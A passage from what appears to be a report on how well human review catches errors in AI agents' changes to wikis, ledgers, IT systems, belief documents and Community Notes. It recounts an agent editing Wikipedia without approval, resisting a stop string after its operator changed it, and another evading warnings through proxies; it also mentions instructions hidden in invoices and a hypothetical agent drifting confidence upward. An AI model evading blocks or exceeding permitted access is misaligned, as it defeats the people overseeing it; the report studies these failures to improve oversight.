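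Editors made 14 of their 15 removals within the first eight hours. On three occasions, a user who found one false claim removed two more as well. Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, explains that patrollers who find a bad edit can look through the same user's other changes. This may be why an earlier test went better. In that test, the professor Alexander Halavais planted subtle errors, including a false claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). If Halavais made his edits from one account, volunteers who found one error could have found the rest the same way. A company can make this search easy by giving an agent its own account, so that a reviewer who finds one mistake can check everything else the agent changed.

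Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the experiment with 33 of the original claims. He inserted them one at a time from various internet addresses, which made them hard to connect. Editors corrected 12 (36%) within 48 hours, which matches an adjusted figure from the first experiment. ClueBot NG was introduced between the two experiments but made no visible difference to this kind of error. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 53%, so the true rate could have risen or fallen considerably.

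Magnus removed any remaining claims himself after the 48 hours, so his experiments don't show how long they would have lasted. The best evidence on that comes from whole articles about things that don't exist. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) collected 21,218 hoax articles that editors of English Wikipedia had deleted. Patrollers check each new article, usually within an hour of publication. Editors marked 90% of the hoaxes as suspicious within an hour of that check and 92% within a day. About 1% lasted more than a year.

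After the first day, the chances of discovery fell sharply. A hoax that had survived one day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. A few hoaxes were widely read; the researchers counted 375 with more than 1,000 views and 24 with more than 10,000. One described an invented Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens. A non-fiction book presented the god as real, and reverting the article could not correct the book.

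These figures make Wikipedia look better than it was, because they cover only hoaxes that somebody found. Kumar and colleagues ran a detection program over the site's history and found others, including a biography of an imaginary popcorn entrepreneur that had been on the site for almost seven years.

### Would a queue have caught them?

Nobody seems to have repeated Magnus's experiment on a Wikipedia edition with Flagged Revisions, so there is no direct answer. A false claim can survive because nobody looked at it or because somebody looked and believed it, and a review queue only fixes the first problem.

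There is some evidence that errors last partly because nobody is looking at them. Magnus's invented claim that David Hume used to wrestle with sportsmen in Bristol stood for almost 52 hours. Then a vandal filled part of the article with sexual nonsense. An editor undid the vandalism at once and, two minutes later, marked the wrestling claim as needing a source. Apparently the editor had only needed a reason to open the page. Something similar happened on a larger scale when the 17 editions switched. The software queued old edits by untrusted users along with new ones, and reviewers reverted many of the old ones, which had been public for some time without anyone undoing them. Tran and colleagues don't report how many of these were believable errors and how many were vandalism.

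Other errors get past people who do look. Roughly a tenth of the hoaxes in the study by Kumar and colleagues were still unmarked an hour after a patroller had checked them. The researchers also showed people 320 pairs of articles, each with one hoax and one real, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. Participants were right 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoaxes were on average slightly longer.

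A program did better on the same pairs, with 86% correct, but only because it also had the creator's editing history and the number of other articles that mentioned the subject. When the researchers limited it to the article's appearance, it scored 47%. The handbook manager is in a similar position, because the useful information is in the memo, not the edit.

Citations can make false claims harder to catch. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2013), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, ranked false statements from easiest to hardest to catch: those with no source, those with a real source that doesn't support them, and those with a source that doesn't exist. Magnus gave no citations, so his claims were the easiest kind to catch. Text from language models usually comes with references. Wiki Education, which trains new contributors, has been checking such text since ChatGPT appeared.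 *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes this work and warns that the text often can't be verified against the sources it cites. A reviewer who doesn't open the references is therefore likely to miss the errors that agents make.

Some errors escape both kinds of check because the record becomes wrong without anyone editing it. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes a study of 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction, and for these the median time to a correction was 3.68 years. Even a careful reviewer could have approved these citations when they were added. An agent that regularly compared citations with a list of retractions would help, and it would only need permission to propose corrections.

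### Approving the editor instead of the edits

Wikipedia has let bots make changes since 2002, but volunteers must approve each bot's task first. The bot's operator describes the task to the volunteers, who usually authorise a short trial and inspect the results. If the results are good, the bot may then write directly, but only for that task and under a person's supervision. An early bot, rambot, turned US census data into thousands of short articles about towns, too many for anyone to review one at a time.

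Volunteers can learn a lot from a trial of a program that treats every page the same way, because its mistakes repeat. A trial is weaker evidence about an agent built on a language model. In DELEGATE-52, a model's score after its first two edits was a poor guide to its score after twenty. A small trial can also miss errors. If a bot makes 50 edits without a fault, its true error rate could still be almost 6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Even so, agents can earn write access for a narrow kind of change through trials.

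Wikidata, the database of facts that Wikipedia's editions share, once tried approving machine-supplied changes individually. When Google decided in 2014 to close Freebase, a similar database, it offered the contents to Wikidata. Volunteers didn't want to import everything unchecked, so a program called the Primary Sources Tool showed them candidate statements to approve or reject. They reviewed only a small part of the millions of candidates. At 20 seconds each, a million statements would take about 5,600 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person.

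### TomWikiAssist and the rules on AI text

In the first week of March 2026, an agent began editing English Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist without going through the approval process for bots. It edited articles about AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones, including "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes "Long Bets" as a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. Patrollers recognised the style as AI-generated and raised the issue on 6 March. The agent then replied that it ran on Claude, and an editor blocked the account.

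Before the block, another editor had posted a string of characters designed to make Claude-based systems stop, and the agent had gone silent. Less than a week later it was active again on its own discussion page, which blocked users can normally still edit. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect, and the agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct. One editor found signs in the agent's public code that its operator had changed the program between the two attempts. The editors then also removed the account's access to the discussion page, which worked because the wiki, rather than the agent's program, enforces this limit.

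Wikipedia's rules on AI were limited at the time. A November 2025 guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, only told editors not to use language models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a broader ban on using them to generate or rewrite the content of any article. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that complaints about AI text had been overwhelming editors. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the result as 40 votes to 2.

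The ban has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as the model adds no content, and to translate articles from a language they know well enough to check the translation. In both cases the editor already knows what the text should mean and can check it quickly, whereas a reviewer who receives a new article on an unfamiliar subject has to look up every claim.

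Enforcing the ban is harder. Quartz notes that the guideline warns against acting on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a language model. Patrollers found TomWikiAssist by its style, without needing to find a false statement first. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and hidden its location behind other people's internet connections. Wikipedia has since added more automatic checks. A filter introduced in September 2026 looks for citations that may have come from AI, and a new warning appears when somebody pastes text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. These checks look for signs of machine-written text, so they would miss an agent that leaves none, whether or not its edits are accurate.

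German Wikipedia already holds newcomers' edits for approval, and its reviewers are among the fastest. Even so, heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that almost two thirds of those voting in February 2026 supported a comprehensive ban on AI text. Editors may still use AI to look for errors. This is stricter than a propose-only permission, because the AI can point out a problem but a person has to write the correction.

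## What do second signatures achieve in ledgers and change management?

A wiki can restore an old page in seconds, but a bank that pays the wrong person may never recover the money. Banks are therefore stricter than most wikis and don't let the person who enters a transaction approve it. Accountants call this separation of duties, and many companies also apply it to changes in their computer systems. It makes fraud harder but is less effective against honest mistakes, because the approver often sees the same misleading screen as the person who made the mistake, or knows too little about the change to judge it.

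### Fraud and mistakes

A clerk who can both enter and approve payments could send company money to a friend. If a second person has to approve each payment, the clerk needs that person's help or has to hope they don't notice. The second person may also catch honest mistakes, such as an extra zero in an amount.

Even a mediocre approver can deter fraud. Suppose a clerk could steal £5,000 but would lose £60,000 in wages and legal costs if caught. If the approver catches 40% of false payments, the clerk's expected loss is £24,000 and the expected gain is £3,000. A catch rate of 8% would be enough to make the expected loss larger than the gain. But the risk of being caught doesn't deter a clerk from mistyping an amount by accident, so at a catch rate of 40%, six in ten of those mistakes still go through.

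A second signature deters a clerk from making false entries because a clerk who is caught can lose their wages. An AI agent has no wages to lose, so a company that replaces the clerk with an agent gives up most of this deterrent and depends on how many bad entries the approver catches. Approval still helps when an outsider hides instructions to the agent in an invoice, because a person also has to approve the false payment, but the outsider can try again at little risk.

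### Why ledgers keep their mistakes

A ledger records each transaction in at least two accounts, so that people can check the two sides against each other. Suppose a bookkeeping agent enters a £280 invoice for office supplies as £2,800 in March, and somebody notices in April. The bookkeeper leaves the March entry in place and adds one entry that cancels it and another with the right amount.

| Date | Entry | Cost of office supplies | Owed to the supplier |
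|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Invoice entered with an extra zero | +£2,800 | +£2,800 |
| 8 April | Reversal of the March entry | −£2,800 | −£2,800 |
| 8 April | Invoice entered correctly | +£280 | +£280 |
| | Balance | £280 | £280 |

The company may already have sent its March accounts to a lender or the tax office. If the bookkeeper erased the entry, nobody could later explain why those accounts showed £2,520 too much spending. A thief with permission to erase entries could also remove the evidence of a theft. A company can therefore let an agent add entries but never alter or delete them. This preserves the history, but it doesn't stop the agent adding wrong entries. An agent that closes the books alone can carry an error from one month into the next. Comparing the two sides of the ledger wouldn't reveal the extra zero, since it appears on both.

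Reversing an entry corrects the books but doesn't bring back money. If the company paid the £2,800 before anyone noticed, the supplier now holds £2,520 that belongs to the company. Park (2022), a judge writing separately in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020*, a case about a mistaken payment, explains that the law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake. But the supplier might have gone bankrupt, and an exception called discharge for value can protect a recipient who was owed the money anyway.

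### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

That exception nearly cost Citibank half a billion dollars. In August 2020 the bank was handling payments on a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan three years early.

Citibank required three people to handle such a transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. The trial court found that, because of a limitation in the bank's loan software, the simplest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan in full, and then divert the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal Citibank account. According to the software's instructions, diverting the principal required changing three fields on the screen.

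A contractor in India entered the transaction and changed only the field labelled "principal". A second contractor checked the entry and saw that the principal field pointed to the internal account, as he expected. A senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, and replied that the principal was going to the internal account. All three believed that changing that one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't give the amount, so the warning looked normal, since the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

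The checkers looked at the setting they thought mattered, and it was correct, so this wasn't rubber-stamping in the usual sense. If each checker had caught 60% of such mistakes, and their misses had been unrelated, only 16% would have passed both. But people who share a misunderstanding miss the same mistakes, so the third signature added almost nothing here. Some hospitals ask two nurses to check a drug dose separately to avoid the same problem.

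A different screen would probably have helped more than a fourth approver. If the manager had seen "$894 million will leave the bank" next to the expected $7.8 million, he wouldn't have needed to know anything about the three fields. Reviewers of other shared records should likewise see what a change will do, as well as the settings or commands that produce it.

Citibank noticed the mistake the next day. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to Choate (2022), a law firm, but others kept more than $500 million. In February 2021 the trial court ruled that they could keep it, because the payments matched what Revlon owed them to the cent and the court accepted that they hadn't known about the mistake.

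In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit set that judgment aside for two reasons. The loan wasn't due until 2023, so the lenders had no right to the principal yet. And a sudden full repayment by a company in financial trouble should have prompted them to ask Citibank about it. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Recovering the money had taken 28 months of litigation and negotiation. If the loan had already been due and the lenders had no reason to suspect a mistake, Citibank might well have lost the money.

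### The $81 trillion near miss

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times, citing internal documents and two people familiar with the matter, reported that the employee entered the payment on a back-up screen that few people at the bank normally used, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee was supposed to delete them and didn't.

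Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025) reports that a second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day, also missed the error. The public accounts don't include detailed testimony like that from the Revlon trial, so it isn't clear whether the official misread the 14-digit amount, didn't look at it or saw a screen that displayed it badly.

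The third employee was checking something different, the bank's account balances, and noticed a problem with them about 90 minutes after the payment was posted (Fortune, 2025). The bank reversed the entry several hours later. This fully corrected the error because no money had left Citigroup. A reversal could not have recovered the money sent to Revlon's lenders.

In this case, a check after the entry caught an error that approval beforehand had missed. The later check compared the entry with other information, and the error was large enough to stand out. A bank's balances would not look strange if someone had typed $2,800 instead of $280. A 90-minute delay could also be too long for a payment to an outsider.

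An automatic limit could have stopped the entry before anyone had to notice it. The amount was about 289 billion times too large and far more than the bank owned. A program that refuses any credit above, say, $10 billion would block such an entry every time, although it would miss most ordinary errors. A company with a bookkeeping agent could set a much lower limit and also require every payment to match an invoice.

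Neither case shows what share of errors a second signature catches. Errors that a second signature stops rarely make the news, and a bank that processes millions of payments could catch nearly all its mistakes and still produce a few spectacular failures. Quartz mentions ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024. A near miss is a case in which a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money, so the count leaves out every mistake that an approver stopped before the payment was processed.

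### Boards that approve changes to computer systems

IT departments have better figures on failures, because they usually log each change to a live system and any outage or other incident that follows. Many large companies send their riskier changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who meet regularly to discuss and approve them. The board's approval is a second signature from people outside the team that made the change.

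The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, examined how well this works in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021). The review drew on more than a million changes that firms made in 2019, as well as questionnaires and workshops. A summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), reports that 98.4% of the changes caused no incident. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2021), reports that the boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board rejected no changes all year.

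Osborne Clarke, a third law firm, reads this as a tendency towards rubber-stamping. The approval rate alone can't establish that, but the incident rate limits the share of bad changes the boards could have caught. Pinsent Masons reports that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident. Suppose boards considered 1,000 major changes and approved 900, of which 34 then caused incidents. The boards caught 100 of 134 bad changes, or 75%, if all the rejected changes would have caused incidents too, and none if the rejected changes were all sound. The FCA's figures are consistent with any share from zero to 75%.

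A board that rejected nothing could have prevented incidents only by other means, such as asking a team to fix its plan before the vote. Having to face a board might also make teams prepare more carefully. On Wikipedia, newcomers showed little sign of taking more care when they knew their edits would be reviewed, but an engineer who has to explain a change to senior colleagues has more reason to be careful.

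The FCA suggests that the boards may act more like "flight control" than as a check on quality. A board can, for example, stop two teams from changing the payment system and the network on the same night. That is useful work, and counting rejections is a poor way to judge it. But Kosli, a software company that sells alternatives to manual approval, quotes the FCA as calling the boards "one of the key assurance controls" that firms used for major changes. If a board only coordinates timing, somebody else has to check whether the change is sound.

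Firms were confident that they could assess risks and approve major changes well, but Osborne Clarke thinks they probably overrated themselves, because the FCA's other findings don't support that confidence. Changes were the root cause of 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers in 2019 but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity.

Emergency changes offer a rough comparison, because companies often give them a faster and lighter approval. They caused incidents 1.5% of the time, slightly less often than changes overall (1.6%). This could mean the usual approval steps add little. The FCA suggests that people take more care in an emergency, or that an incident is already open when the change is made, so any new trouble might not be counted separately. An emergency fix may also be smaller than a planned upgrade.

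The review doesn't show that firms should abandon oversight, since firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms that released changes more often also had more success, and the FCA lists heavy reliance on manual review among the practices that contributed to failures. These are correlations, and well-run firms probably do many of these things at once. The sample also seems to have been only about 24 firms, judging by the number of incidents per firm that Pinsent Masons gives.

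### What DORA found about outside approval

DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has surveyed a much larger group of organisations about the same practice, though it relies on what individual employees report. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* draws on a survey of almost 1,000 people who work in or with technology teams. It sorts their organisations into four groups by how often they release changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from a failure, and what share of changes cause a failure.

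Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group if a board or senior manager outside the team had to approve significant changes. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. An earlier report had a similar result. According to Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014), outside approval slowed delivery considerably "while doing almost nothing to improve stability".

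One sentence in the 2019 report describes the earlier research as finding a negative correlation between heavy approval and failure rates. Read literally, this means that organisations with boards had fewer failures. It is probably a slip, since Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes another account of the research that reports no correlation with failure rates.

DORA's explanation for the lack of benefit is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. The arithmetic supports part of this. If a share *p* of changes contain a fault, the chance that a release of *n* changes contains at least one is

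1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 2%, a release of one change fails 2% of the time, and a release of 30 changes fails 45%. Grouping the changes doesn't alter the total number of faults, but it makes each failure harder to trace because any of the 30 changes could be the cause. Undoing the release also removes the other 29 changes, which may have been fine. DORA reports that its data supported the link between more approvals, larger releases and more failures.

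The survey can't show that boards cause poor performance, because each person answered only once and the results don't show which came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so boards would be common at struggling companies even if they helped.

The figure of 2.6 also reflects speed more than safety. An organisation in the lowest group releases changes no more than once a month and takes at least a month to get a finished change to users. Waiting for a monthly board meeting could bring an organisation close to meeting these criteria without causing any extra failures. The result on failure rates is more relevant to whether approval catches mistakes, but "no evidence" of a benefit is a weak finding because DORA doesn't report how large a benefit the survey could have missed.

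The sample may also have biased the results. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that the sample is probably limited to organisations familiar with DevOps, a way of working that favours small, frequent, automated releases. People who have adopted DevOps may dislike boards and so describe them unfavourably. DORA did check whether industry or company size explained its results on performance. Companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which DORA attributes partly to their heavyweight processes.

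The survey casts doubt on whether outside boards prevent many failures, but it doesn't prove that they cause any. It gives stronger evidence that they cause delays, which are hard to avoid when a change has to wait for a meeting.

### A colleague and a set of tests

Payment-card rules and the US government's security framework both require separation of duties, and DORA agrees that no one person should control a change from start to finish. It recommends that the second signature come from a colleague on the same team, who approves each change during code review, while software records who wrote it and who approved it. DORA argues that members of a review board who are far removed from a change might not understand its implications. Automated tests then check for faults before and after release.

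For the staff handbook, the equivalent of an advisory board would be a weekly meeting of department heads. They would see a list of the agent's edits and could ask whether any clashed with a planned announcement, but few of them would have read the memo about annual leave. The personnel manager has read it, or can read it, and doesn't need to wait for the meeting. The meeting would still suit decisions such as whether every office should have the same leave limit.

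Reviewers who are close to the work can also share the same false beliefs, as the three people at Citibank did about the loan software they all knew. Developers who review each other's code can have the same problem, and in the experiments with planted errors, reviewers with relevant skills still missed many of the errors. DORA's survey compares approval processes but doesn't measure how many bad changes peer reviewers catch, so its case for peer review rests mainly on speed and on what the automated tests add.

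Automated checks work best for rules that somebody can write down. DORA gives the example of blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a set threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. Ledgers have many rules like this and handbooks have fewer, though a program could at least flag any handbook edit that changes a number.

DORA also warns against sending every change through the same process, because that leaves reviewers less attention for the risky ones. It found that respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. That result has the same weaknesses as the one about boards, but explaining the process takes little effort.

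### Accountants reviewing an AI's entries

Accounting software now often proposes a category, such as travel or office supplies, for each transaction, and an accountant accepts or corrects it. For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used one company's AI-based software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to other work.

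The software also gives each entry a confidence score. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Choi works, senior accountants tended to step in when the score dropped. Junior staff more often accepted entries even when the software had marked them as uncertain, and gained less from using it. CFO Dive also reports a risk of the opposite mistake, quoting the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may "under-utilize the AI's suggestions". In the researchers' survey, 62% of accountants were worried about errors.

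This is some of the closest evidence on people reviewing an AI's proposed changes to a working ledger, but it measures when accountants intervened, not the share of errors they caught. A senior accountant who changes an uncertain entry may be correcting a mistake or replacing one defensible category with another. Senior and junior staff may also handle different clients. The firms chose to adopt the software, so those that expected to benefit most may have adopted it first.

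Choi and Xie registered an experiment in 2025 to address some of these problems. They planned to recruit about 300 accountants, have them categorise transactions and reconcile accounts with or without AI, and study errors as well as productivity. They don't seem to have published results from it, or from any pilot that tested how accountants handle the AI's errors.

Even if experienced accountants do catch more errors among uncertain entries, the benefit depends on how many of the errors the software marks as uncertain. Let *s* be the share of bad entries that it marks, *c*₁ the catch rate for those, and *c*₀ the catch rate for the rest. The overall catch rate is then

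*c* = *sc*₁ + (1 − *s*)*c*₀.

Suppose the software marks 60% of its bad entries as uncertain. A senior accountant who catches 80% of the marked bad entries and 10% of the unmarked ones catches 52% overall. A junior who catches only 30% of the marked ones and 10% of the unmarked ones catches 22%. If the software marks only 20% of its bad entries, the senior catches 24% and the junior 14%, so experience makes much less difference.

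These numbers are invented, but a company could measure *s* for its own software by checking how confident the software was when it made errors that have since been found. The result would probably make the software look better than it is, since people are more likely to have found the errors it marked. The handbook agent's mistake about annual leave could easily have been unmarked, because the memo clearly states a new limit of ten days, and an agent that overlooked the line about Dublin would have no reason to report any doubt.

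## What is different about documents that record beliefs?

A statement such as "we think supplier X is 70% likely to fail" is harder to review than a code change or a ledger entry because there is almost nothing to check it against. A reviewer can run tests on code, compare a payment with its invoice, or compare the handbook's leave limit with the memo. But nobody can look up the correct probability that a supplier will fail, and the reviewer may know less about the supplier than an agent that has just read its accounts, its delivery records and every news article about it.

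A belief document is a maintained text that states what a group believes is true or likely, why, and how confident the group is. A company's risk register is one example.

Even the outcome is a weak test of a single belief. Suppose one version of the document gives X a 60% chance of failing within a year and another gives it 90%. Failure is only 1.5 times as likely under the second version as under the first, and survival is four times as likely under the first as under the second, so neither result would settle which estimate was better. And if the company stops ordering from X because of the document, the lost orders may help cause the predicted failure.

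### How ten small edits become one large change

Suppose a purchasing team keeps a page about its suppliers, and an agent with a propose-only permission maintains it. At first, the page lists a 60% chance that supplier X will go bankrupt within a year. X has delivered late twice, and a trade newspaper reports that X's bank may have cut its credit. But X has just won a large order from a hospital group, and Priya, one of the buyers, thinks the delays came from a warehouse move. Over the next few months, the agent proposes ten edits, and the purchasing manager accepts them all.

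| | Edit | Agent's reason | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes "may have cut its credit" to "has cut its credit" | Matches the article's headline | 63% |
| 2 | Adds a second article about the credit cut | Provides another source | 67% |
| 3 | Lists "shortage of cash" as a warning sign | Follows from the late deliveries and the credit cut | 70% |
| 4 | Moves the hospital order to an appendix | Shortens the page | 70% |
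| 5 | Replaces "70% likely" with "likely" | Makes the page easier to read | "likely" |
| 6 | Replaces "likely" with "75% likely" | Follows the style guide, which defines "likely" as 75% | 75% |
| 7 | Cites the finance team's risk summary, which also expects X to fail | Shows that another team agrees | 80% |
| 8 | Removes Priya's objection | The warehouse move is over | 83% |
| 9 | Rounds the figure | Avoids false precision | 85% |
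| 10 | Matches the purchasing plan, which says 90% | Keeps company documents consistent | 90% |

None of these edits adds evidence. The second article repeats the first, and the "shortage of cash" is a guess based on facts already counted on the page. The finance team and whoever wrote the purchasing plan both took their summaries from this page.

A manager who compares each edit with the previous version sees a change of five points at most, with a sensible reason attached. To spot the problem with edit 2, the manager would have to read both articles and notice that one copied the other. Comparing the page with its original version shows that the stated confidence has risen by 30 points and both reasons for doubt have disappeared from the main text, although the evidence is still the same two late deliveries and the same newspaper report.

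Bayes' rule shows how much evidence the rise would have needed:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the new evidence is if X is heading for bankruptcy than if it isn't. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. The team would therefore have needed evidence six times as likely if X were failing. Spread evenly over ten edits, that is a ratio of only about 1.2 each, which hardly seems worth arguing about.

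If the agent's edits were as likely to lower the figure as to raise it, they would mostly cancel out. Ten random steps of three points typically move a figure by nine or ten points, so a rise of 30 requires edits that mostly push the same way. *Memory as Metabolism* (2026), a design for wikis that a language model keeps for one user, gives a reason to expect this. Protecting the entries that many other pages depend on makes the dominant interpretation harder to dislodge and contrary evidence easier to dismiss. This is an argument about design, and nobody seems to have measured how stated confidence changes over months of an agent's edits to a real belief document. DELEGATE-52 measured damage to a document's content instead.

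### When a document becomes its own source

Edits 7 and 10 are circular because the agent treats text that came from the page as support for the page. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) describes a wiki that makes this easy by having agents save web search results and their own answers to its pages. In one example, the agents answered a later question from a saved page without searching the web again. That saves money, but if the saved page is wrong, the next answer will be too.

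*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) simulates small communities in which language models write new articles from earlier ones. It finds that errors can keep circulating even when the articles no longer endorse them. An article that mentions a rumour only to doubt it still passes the rumour on to the next writer.

The problem is similar when several agents share one memory. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents that could add claims to a common store. The researchers invented the scenarios, so they knew which claims were true and which sources had copied each other. Another copy of the agents' language model then answered questions using only the store. The researchers ran the experiment with four language models, including Claude Opus 5.

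When the store held one false belief and no true belief to contradict it, the answering model stated the falsehood as fact in 97% to 99% of tests. When a true belief stood beside it, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of tests and both answers in another 29%. The true belief helped less when false beliefs outnumbered true ones, and the researchers could measure its effect in only one type of scenario. This result is still a good reason to keep Priya's objection on the page, where later readers, including other agents, will see it.

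The researchers also tested rules for deciding which claims to let into the store. Several rules required independent support and ignored near-identical copies. These blocked word-for-word copies, but reworded copies usually got through, and the answering model then repeated the falsehood in 65% to 72% of tests. The same rules also rejected most true claims. When Claude judged the claims, it let in 47% of the false ones and 44% of the true ones, so its approval was almost useless for telling them apart.

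The most successful rule accepted only uncontradicted claims from sources labelled as authoritative. It cut the repetition of false beliefs to between 6% and 9% of tests overall, but the rate was 70% in cases where the researchers labelled a reworded copy as an official record.

Circular citation did not create many new errors in these tests. When Li and colleagues stopped Claude's agents from reading the shared store, the agents made about 75% fewer claims, but the number of false claims entering the store fell only from 28 to 27. The agents had mostly been agreeing with errors that came from outside. That agreement could still persuade a reviewer who counts sources, as in edit 7, though the researchers did not test this. The runs also lasted only six rounds, far fewer than a company's document would go through.

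Showing a reviewer the original evidence may not be enough either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents sharing a feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when a model acting as judge could read the original material.

### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is the best live test of AI proposals about disputed claims. Volunteers propose short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, but people's ratings still decide which ones X displays. Like the purchasing manager, the raters have to judge claims that no automatic test can settle, although the notes don't state degrees of confidence.

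A simple majority is not enough for a note to appear. As R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains, X looks for notes that people with different political views both find helpful. In simplified form, its software models each rating as

rating = *μ* + *g* + *h* + *v* · *s*,

where *μ* is the average rating, *g* is how generous the rater usually is, *h* is the note's general helpfulness, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. The software infers viewpoints from how people have rated other notes. If only one side likes a note, the term *v* · *s* accounts for most of its good ratings and *h* stays low. X displays the note if *h* passes a threshold, which in practice takes at least ten ratings.

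AI programs now write about half of the Community Notes that X displays. They wrote 13.9% from September 2025 to March 2026, according to R Street Institute. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI writers wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own AI writer, which by June was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones.

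Raters seem to like AI notes at least as much as human ones. In the R Street data, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, though the two groups often covered different posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, but the AI notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings, and the scoring formula marks down notes with few ratings. In individual ratings, politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher out of 100. The lead was smaller among raters with stronger views, especially on the right.

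Human feedback has not helped AI-drafted notes get displayed. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that X displayed only 1.8% of the notes that an AI drafted and then revised using people's suggestions. Half of these notes had five raters or fewer, so most never had a realistic chance of being displayed.

Ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. A 2024 study that Miller and colleagues cite found that 97% of the human-written notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Nobody seems to have published a similar check of a large sample of AI-written notes.

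The difference matters because X trains its AI writer on what raters have found helpful. Other models discard drafts that raters would probably dislike, and the system deletes notes that get poor early ratings. This saves raters a lot of time, because the AI writer produces more than half of the displayed notes but uses only 22% of the ratings. But training it to win approval could teach it to please raters as well as to get the facts right. X's research paper warned that raters might approve "persuasive but inaccurate notes", according to *Everything that could go wrong with X’s new AI-written community notes*.

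Raters do stop some false notes. During the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, screenshots of a news site's partly updated vote counts started a rumour of fraud. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes an AI-drafted note that repeated part of the rumour. Other notes cited Grok, X's chatbot, which often had few sources other than posts spreading the rumour. None of these wrong notes got enough support from raters to appear.

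A proposed note can also do harm while it is pending. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that a proposed note wrongly dated a video of a protest in Boston to 2017. X never displayed the note publicly, but screenshots spread, and a US senator repeated the claim.

Requiring broad agreement also keeps many accurate notes from appearing. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, recalls that none of the notes correcting the Los Angeles rumour passed either. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) describes a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which 93.1% of the false claims about the midterm elections had no note. The R Street figures imply that about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes had no final verdict by March 2026. Some were probably wrong or unnecessary, but others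 had too few raters.

### Can a reviewer judge a well-argued proposal?

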